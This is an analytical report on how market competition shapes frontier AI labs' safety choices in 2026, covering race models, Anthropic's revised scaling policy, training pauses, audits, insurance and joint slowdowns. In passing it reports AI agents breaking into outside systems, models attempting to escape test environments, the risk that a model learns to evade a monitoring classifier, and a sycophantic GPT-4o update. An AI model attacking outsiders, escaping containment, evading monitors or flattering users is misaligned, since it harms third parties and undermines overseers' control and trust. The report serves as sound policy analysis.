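If the first to launch keeps only 60%, the gain falls to 0.064. A company that expects its rival to wait will then also wait. But if it expects the rival to launch, it will launch too, because the two would share the early losses and each would lose only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. The same two companies can be cautious or reckless depending on what each expects the other to do, so a rumour that a competitor is about to launch could lead a company to shorten its testing.

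Competition can also make companies too slow. If private tests are unreliable and two companies' systems are similar, each company can learn a lot about its own product from the other's launch, so each would like the other to go first. They may then launch early less often than would be best for the two of them together. Choi and colleagues find that as danger rises, companies first launch too early, then hold back too much, and finally don't launch early at all, with or without competition. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that is waiting for a rival from one whose product isn't ready.

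### Who loses more from a disruption

Competition might make it easier for a firm to make a costly change. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2012), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, consider firms that have to cut output temporarily when they adopt a new technology. The cost of the change includes the profit on sales that they lose or delay. The interruption costs a monopolist more because it charges higher prices and so earns more on each sale.

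The same argument applies to a safety change that interrupts sales. Suppose a monopolist and a firm with many competitors serve the same number of users, so the change would prevent the same amount of harm at each. The monopolist earns 100 a week, and the competitive firm, which has to charge much less, earns 10. A four-week interruption costs the monopolist 400 and the competitive firm 40. If the change is worth 200 to each firm, only the competitive firm will make it.

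But the competitor's users can switch to another company. Suppose each week of interruption also carries a 2% chance that a group of customers worth 5,000 will leave for good. This adds an expected loss of 100 a week. The competitor then loses 440 in total, slightly more than the monopolist, and neither firm makes the change.

If the monopolist earns *M* a week, the competitor earns *C*, and each week the competitor has a chance *p* of losing customers worth *V*, then an interruption of *w* weeks loses the monopolist *wM* and the competitor *w*(*C* + *pV*). The competitor loses more when

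*pV* > *M* − *C*.

Here *M* − *C* is 90, so with customers worth 5,000 the turning point is a 1.8% chance per week. At 1% the competitor would lose 240, and at 5% it would lose 1,040. The length of the interruption doesn't affect the comparison, as long as customers are equally likely to leave each week.

In practice, customers may be patient at first. If none leave during the first two weeks and each has a 4% chance of leaving every week after that, the competitor still loses 440 from a four-week interruption. It loses only 20 from a two-week interruption, compared with 200 for the monopolist. Competition would then favour short repairs and discourage long ones, so a manager would do well to divide a long repair into parts.

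AI companies' safety changes in 2026 mostly interrupted training, testing and new features, while the companies went on selling their existing models. They gave up little current profit, so the effect that Holmes and colleagues describe applied only weakly. The main risk was that rivals would release better models in the meantime. A monopolist doesn't face this risk, because its customers can only wait. Anthropic depends on revenue from its newest models, which suggests that a company with an ageing model could lose customers quickly, though some of that revenue must have come from existing customers who moved to a newer Claude model. Competition therefore probably makes frontier AI developers less willing to accept a long pause in research.

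### Customers who pay for safety

Companies might also compete on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider decides how much to invest first, then bargains with the agencies over fees, and each agency decides how much to add before competing for customers.

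Rivalry generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Each agency spends money to gain this advantage, although its rivals' spending cancels much of it out. Suppose doubling the amount of safety training data halves the number of accidents, and the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, the total safety training behind each agency's chatbot is then above the level that maximises the industry's profit, by about 15% with two agencies and about 53% with five.

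However, each chatbot in the same example gets about 17% less safety training with five agencies than with two, because more competition leaves each agency with less profit to protect. Competition raises safety compared with what the agencies would choose together, but the amount of safety training can still fall. A report that competition "increases safety investment" could refer to either the comparison or the amount, and only the amount affects how likely a traveller is to get bad advice.

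The provider, by contrast, sells one model to everybody, so having more customers gives it more reason to make that model safe. But it has to bargain with them for a share of the benefit. If it could spend 10 on training that would save its customers 15, but could recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it would get back 7.5 and so wouldn't do the training. Tsoy finds that, for this reason, the provider may spend less than would maximize the industry's profit. It does somewhat better with subscriptions than with fees for each word the model processes, because subscriptions don't discourage use.

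Tsoy's results show that business customers can create a demand for safety where faults cost them money. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, since the model's faults would have put off business customers. The flattering GPT-4o update was the opposite case, because trial users liked the fault. The results don't show how rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic affects either company, because Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes a single provider whose reputation doesn't suffer from accidents.

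Customers also have to find out about a fault before they can punish it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions moves faster, but there is some chance that people discover the neglect and nobody adopts its product. Suppose skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, so that it gets two thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. If people discover the neglect a quarter of the time, its average share falls back to half, which cancels the advantage. This calculation leaves out the expense of the precautions, the prize for finishing first and the risk of disaster.

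A 25% chance of exposure is plausible for a coding assistant that deletes files, but much less plausible for a release test shortened by three weeks, because the people who can see that decision are mostly employees. Market demand therefore protects the safety work that customers can check, and Dafoe's point suggests that this is largely the work least at risk.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

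Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company plans to manage the dangers of more capable models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

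The new condition closely resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team can be only as safe as its lead allows. It is unusually direct evidence for the fourth premise because the company made its position in the race part of the rule. With most companies, outsiders have to infer from timing or leaked messages that rivals influenced a safety decision.

If a careful company stops and less careful ones continue, customers and researchers may move to the less careful ones, and the danger may hardly fall. In Gan's model, when only one company adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so risk falls much less than if all of them had to slow down. Gan lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who have objected that a company that slows its research may lose its commercial lead. This is a serious argument against slowing down alone,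 even though it is convenient for a company that wants to keep growing.

However, a promise that depends on having a lead is weakest in a close race, when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the fewest precautions. Anthropic presumably judges for itself whether its lead is significant. A pledge may also influence rivals. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Participants in the race experiment adjusted to what their opponents did. By dropping its pledge, Anthropic gave up some chance of influencing its rivals.

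How much the company gave up by revising its pledge depends on whether anyone had believed it. A company that can remove a promise by revising its own document has made only a weak commitment, and rivals may have known that already. The revision will make such promises harder to believe, including those of other companies.

Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge doesn't fully meet the standard for a discouraged safety change. The company could have kept the pledge, and competition was a reason for dropping it, but nobody has identified a particular pause that the old policy would have required and the new one avoided. The revision also makes later cases harder to judge, because once a company relaxes its stated aims, the same decision no longer falls short of them.

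Barkett and colleagues' test, which looks at what prompts a policy change, suggests drift because the new pause clause refers to the company's lead over competitors. This result applies only to the pause clause, not the whole policy, since the new reports could still be a better safeguard than the pledge if they reveal faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

### Why rivals paused that summer

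The news site Transformer's February 2026 article on the change was titled *The end of voluntary pauses*. But between April and September, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training or other work to improve safety, although no law required them to. These pauses were brief or partial, whereas the old pledge would have covered a pause of any length. The companies showed that they would accept weeks of disruption in a close race, but a year-long pause would be a much harder test of that willingness.

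Some of the safety work helped the companies compete. Anthropic postponed a new base model to improve its protection against theft, and a company whose best model is stolen may lose its lead. Repairing training environments can also make models better. Dafoe's reasoning implies that competition shouldn't discourage such work much, so these pauses are weak evidence that companies will protect people who aren't their customers.

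The pauses that followed the break-ins are harder to explain in this way. OpenAI shut down its training service after its agents had attacked another company, and much of the later work was meant to stop its models from harming outsiders. The incident itself probably changed the calculation. In the earlier example, a competitor loses 440 from a four-week interruption. If managers believe there is a 2% chance of an incident that would damage the company by 10,000, a pause that prevents it is worth only 200, so they will carry on. After one incident, they might put the chance of another at 10%, which makes the same pause worth 1,000, more than the 440 it loses them.

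An accident at one company can also change its rivals' beliefs, because AI systems have a lot in common. Suppose, in Choi and colleagues' model, that two companies' systems each have a 20% chance of being unsafe, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If one system proves unsafe, the other company should raise its estimate for its own untested system from 20% to 60%. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude models in the same month that OpenAI discovered its agents' attack. The two events gave both companies a reason to be cautious at the same time, though the dates don't show that one led to the other.

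Pausing at the same time also harms each company less, since neither gains much ground on the other. There is no sign that OpenAI and Anthropic arranged to do so. Anthropic didn't disclose its pauses until the end of August, so OpenAI paused in July without public assurance that its closest rival would do the same.

Customers seem to have mattered less at this stage. No published account attributes the July and August pauses to lost customers, though both companies sell to businesses that care about security and could have expected complaints. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a fault that customers would have disliked, and OpenAI shelved it only in September, after two months of incidents.

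Regulators probably didn't prompt the first pauses, because the Federal Trade Commission didn't confirm its investigation until the end of September. OpenAI may still have expected an official response to the attack on Hugging Face and wanted to be able to show that it had acted. But no regulator had yet made a safety failure as expensive for an AI developer as the states' lawsuits had become for Meta.

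The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main government measure of that autumn, left the incentive to hurry in place. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, committing to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety, but in Gan's model each company gains as much from speeding up as before. Even if every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the assumed share, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

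## Ways of changing the incentive, and how each can fail

Each of the four premises suggests a remedy. A company can make safety changes easier, reward people for making them, give the decision to someone it doesn't judge by releases, or agree with its rivals on limits that slow them all. OpenAI and Anthropic tried or proposed all of these in 2026. Most of the schemes were only months old by December, so there is more evidence about their design than about their results.

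### Making safety changes cheaper

A safeguard takes the least work to build before many other systems depend on the old design. In the earlier break-even example, converting five systems instead of 20 would have cut the time to recover the initial loss from about 67 weeks to about 17.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved some controls into the infrastructure that all its research shares. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the systems that run OpenAI's models, so research teams don't each have to write their own shutdown procedure. But a fast shutdown helps only if someone knows it is needed, and in July OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

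Anthropic built a classifier that checks what a model is about to do in a test environment. If the model tries to escape, the classifier can block the attempt, end the task and alert staff without waiting for a person to act. This should make safety less disruptive, because one suspicious task can end while the others continue. But Anthropic had to modify the classifier before using it in training, since a model that loses reward whenever it is caught may learn to evade the classifier.

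Another approach is to reserve resources for safety work. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety work, but in May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under control. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that the team hadn't received the promised computing power because the company was focused on new products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman reaffirmed the pledge later that year.

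A company can easily promise a percentage of its computing power to safety work, but the promise is hard to check. If it reserves 20% of the computing power it has today and its total then doubles three times, the reserve will be 2.5% of the new total. Managers can also meet the figure by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety work. Giving safety work priority in the queue is easier to check, because anyone can see which job ran first. OpenAI used this method in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment workloads to secure systems ahead of other research.

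Automating review also saves staff time, but human reviewers can still be the bottleneck. Suppose a monitor flags 100 training environments a week, 40 of them faulty, and reviewers can examine only 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week, and a faster monitor would make it grow more quickly. A more precise monitor that flagged the same 40 faulty environments but only 20 sound ones would stop the growth. Anthropic's reviewers faced roughly this problem in spring 2026.

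Handing the judgement itself to AI is riskier. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

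### Rewarding safety work

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, they make the senior leader in charge of a training run directly responsible for its safety and for the response to any incident, and include this responsibility in performance reviews. This addresses the second premise, because a leader judged partly on safety has a career reason to delay an unsafe run, though the effect will depend on what the reviewers count.

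The obvious measure is the number of incidents, but rewarding a lower number can easily punish good work. Suppose a team's models misbehave 40 times in a year and its monitors catch half of these cases, so it records 20 incidents. The next year the team reduces the misbehaviour to 30 cases and improves its monitors to catch 90% of them, so it records 27. The models are safer and the company knows more about their faults, but a leader with a bonus for fewer incidents would lose it. The same leader could earn the bonus by leaving the monitors alone or by classing doubtful cases as false alarms.

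Experience in other industries makes this a realistic worry. Uber admitted that counting the miles its cars drove without human help could make operators hesitate to take control, and Repenning and Sterman found engineers hiding faults from managers who pressed them to meet targets. Both cases show that people conceal or tolerate problems when a record of those problems would count against them, but neither involved a safety bonus, so they don't show how much a bonus would suppress reports.

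Barkett and colleagues recommend the opposite approach, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Reports there are anonymous and carry no blame, and they are used to find weaknesses in the aviation system. An AI company that adopted this approach would have to stop using these reports to grade its staff. It could still reward work that it can inspect, such as a finished repair or a new test that finds a real fault. Safety is hard to measure accurately, so small rewards are probably better than large ones.

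When Anthropic moved staff to security work in April 2026, it set exit criteria that gave engineers who wanted to return to product work a non-financial reason to finish the repairs properly. But the security work didn't cover outside evaluations, and Anthropic was mostly checking only a sample of evaluation records after the tests had finished. A team could therefore meet its criteria without fixing the weakness that caused trouble in July. Exit criteria also stop influencing people once they return to their old projects, where the old rewards still apply.

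### Did OpenAI keep its promise to block launches?

In 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. If it keeps this promise, favourable user figures alone will no longer be enough to approve a launch.

OpenAI kept part of the promise when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, but in that case it had test results to rely on. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman described the decision as a normal one about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. The flattering GPT-4o update was a harder case, because users liked it and its scores were good.

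There is no public record of OpenAI blocking a launch on testers' impressions alone. This is weak evidence that the company broke its promise, since it would have little reason to announce that it had dropped a routine update. Outsiders could judge better if OpenAI published, with each release, any objections from expert testers and what it did about them. OpenAI promised in 2025 to explain the known limitations of each update. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly. Their comments could include opinions that aren't captured by measuring how often users return, though volunteers may be unusually fond of the product.

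A company also needs a rule for how much doubt is enough to stop an update. Suppose ten experts test each update independently, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a good update and a 30% chance of noticing a serious fault in a bad one.

| Objections needed to block | Good updates blocked | Bad updates blocked |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% |

If one tester's objection were enough to block an update, the company would block so many good ones that managers would soon start to overrule the testers. Requiring two objections would still stop most of the bad updates and give managers much less reason to ignore the testers. Real testers talk to one another, so their opinions aren't independent, but a company could collect their opinions separately before any discussion. It could also set the required number of objections in advance, so that a manager couldn't decide on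 release day that the doubts were too vague.

### Who can stop a training run or launch

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership can reject its safety group's advice. The September 2026 guidelines for training runs require senior leaders, including the run's research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the evidence. Each of them can veto the run, so the head of safety can now stop it without persuading anyone else.

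This is a real gain in authority, but the holders of two of those three posts lead research and presumably want the run to go ahead. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have authority that managers under pressure to release can't override. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. A head of safety whom the chief executive can replace may use the veto sparingly, even with the formal right to use it every week.

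OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that each model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and that the new requirements slowed releases. If so, the requirements sometimes affect decisions, but the company doesn't report how many runs or launches its reviewers have stopped.

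The guidelines also require a written dissent. A colleague who didn't help draft the team's argument looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately, and the team has to respond. Assigning someone to object makes objecting safer, because nobody can treat an assigned objection as disloyalty. But the objections can become a formality, especially if the same few colleagues take turns criticising one another's projects.

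A company can also reply to an objection without changing anything. OpenAI executives answered the two employees who warned about poor monitoring, but the employees still needed someone else to take the matter to. Barkett and colleagues therefore want objections to go to people outside the management chain as well.

Staff must also believe that they can object safely. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October of, among other things, passing sensitive information to an outside review group without following procedure. The company promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, colleagues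 who work with outside reviewers may now share less with them. Clear written rules on what staff may share would reduce that risk.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

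A safety case is attractive because it reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced. The team that wants to proceed has to show that the system is safe, so a missing test counts against the release. A team preparing a safety case for the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have had to explain how it knew the update wasn't sycophantic, and it had no test to cite.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the September guidelines, would require structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most capable models. The documents cover how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run must pause automatically. If a weakness undermines the documents' safety argument, the company must follow a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI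 calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The main technical difficulty is showing that safeguards don't fail together. Suppose a run has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing to stop an escape. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if a single configuration error also has a 2% chance of disabling all three, the total is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times higher. A team could describe each safeguard accurately and still give a badly wrong estimate of the overall risk. The shared credential that left many OpenAI workloads exposed in the summer was this kind of weakness.

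thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced system safe, partly because a list covers only the dangers its writers think of. He also wanted OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to do harm as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a company could read a series of blocked escapes as proof that its safeguards work, when they also show that the model keeps trying to escape.

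### Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, is the main source for the terms below.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
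| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, speaking mainly to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
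| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The arrangement has some strengths. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

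Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

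An evaluator who studies only models and test results can find a fault, but can't tell whether a manager postponed a proposed repair to meet a deadline. Evidence of such a delay is in messages and meetings. The doubts about GPT-4o's flattery, for example, appeared in a Slack channel. thezvi points out that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is where such evidence would matter most. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems better suited to finding it, because METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

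Neither company's original pledge specified a penalty for breaking it. Evaluators also depend on the companies for future access, and sometimes for other benefits. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which speaks well of its independence, but an evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the company. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have funding from sources other than the developers, and access that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill.

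### Audits and lawsuits

A company that reviews its systems carefully may fall behind if its competitors don't do the same. All six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, as the Associated Press reported, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can therefore choose its assessors, negotiate what they see and still claim to be meeting its commitments.

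Williams and Scurrell point out that aviation, medicine and finance all require outside checks. Regulators certify new aircraft, drug makers must keep tracking side effects after approval, and independent auditors examine company accounts. But a law that requires outside checks can still leave most of the work to insiders. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled concerns raised by their own engineers. An audit law for AI would need to specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may read and what happens when a company fails an audit.

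Lawsuits can lead to enforceable orders, but they are slow. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If such cases succeed, every developer will have more to lose by neglecting safety. Lawsuits can also reveal internal warnings, as the cases against Meta did. The most likely bad effect is that company lawyers will tell staff to stop putting warnings in writing, which would make it harder to detect the next time a company discourages a safety change.

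### Insurance

Insurance can turn the cost of a rare disaster into a regular expense that managers see. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident with $20 billion in damages, so its expected damages are $200 million a year. Without insurance, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, and a manager who halves the risk will probably see no saving. If an insurer charges for the actual risk, the same work cuts the annual premium from about $200 million to about $100 million, and the saving appears in next year's budget.

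Insurance therefore addresses the second premise as well as the fourth, but only if the premium depends on the developer's risk. If the insurer charges every developer the same, safety work saves a company no money. The company also has less to fear from an accident because the insurer will pay for it, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to outweigh moral hazard, for example by inspecting customers, setting each one's premium separately, leaving them to bear part of any loss or refusing to cover careless ones.

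Insurers have sometimes done the reverse. Trout cites cases in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Insurers also have little experience of AI disasters to base prices on. He therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement that would lead a few major developers to share one specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual that they own together. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care how its rivals behave. The requirement would rule out "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they have no reason to be strict with their owner.

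Trout thinks this is unlikely unless governments require it. Even then, no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes AI companies discuss, so a premium based on what the insurer can pay would understate the danger.

### Slowing down together

In the earlier example, a firm with many competitors loses 40 units in sales during a four-week interruption and another 400 because customers may leave for good. If every firm stops for the same four weeks, customers have nowhere better to go, and the loss falls to about 40. A safety change worth 200 becomes worthwhile, even though the firm still rewards the same things and makes decisions the same way.

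Many people in the industry want an arrangement like this. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the companies' separate pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

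In December 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI argued that common standards would protect careful companies from losing out, and complained that it had paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

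The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. But the figure depends on how the software divides text into tokens. If one model reads a passage as 100 tokens and gives each a probability of one in ten, and another reads it as 50 tokens and gives each one in a hundred, they predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 10 and 100. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

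Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which partly exists to stop rivals jointly restricting what they offer. thezvi argues that this problem disappears if a law or a court requires the agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could write the rules but would need legal backing to impose them on anyone else. The Trump administration and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, oppose a slowdown. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wants international standards to solve such collective action problems. But a country that expects to gain from speed has the same reason as a company to stay out.

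A company can sometimes hold back releases without an agreement with its rivals. In September, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the strongest model, should release nothing more powerful until the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own top models or someone else caught up. A company loses little by doing this because it can resume as soon as a rival advances, but the restraint may not last for the same reason. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November would have ended it after about seven weeks.

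### Cost, smaller firms and compliance on paper

Stricter safety requirements may keep new companies out of the market. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead will squeeze profits and make it harder for others to build advanced models. Fixed costs are probably the bigger obstacle. A 20% overhead grows with the amount of computing a company monitors, but a 20-person review team would be 0.4% of the staff at a company of 5,000 and 20% at a company of 100. Large companies may therefore support rules they can easily afford and their smaller rivals can't.

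Regulators can reduce this problem by tying the rules to what a model can do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring requirement for training and tests involving tool use applies only to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A law written the same way would exempt small firms with weaker models. It would still cover small firms with equally powerful models, as it should, because an attack by their agents would do as much damage as one by a large company's. Governments could pay for shared testing facilities so that these firms didn't have to build their own.

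In Tsoy's model of chatbot providers, a minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but a strict minimum lowers profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show how strict the rules should be where a single accident could kill many people. For those risks, losing a provider that can't afford adequate safeguards may be acceptable.

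Nearly every remedy can fail because companies may comply only on paper. Barkett and colleagues warn that an organisation can complete all its safety procedures and still cause a disaster, because people gradually come to accept warning signs. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, also doubts that new rules are enough. He wants AI companies to have overlapping protections like those of a nuclear plant or a busy airport, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

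Practical tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork. OpenAI learned more about its defences by having agents attack them than it could have from a description. An outside evaluator could also test the people, by staging a harmless breach in a training run and timing their response. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving serious alerts would be a clear standard. The evaluator would have to choose the date without telling the team, and the company would have to accept that some drills would interrupt work shortly before a release.
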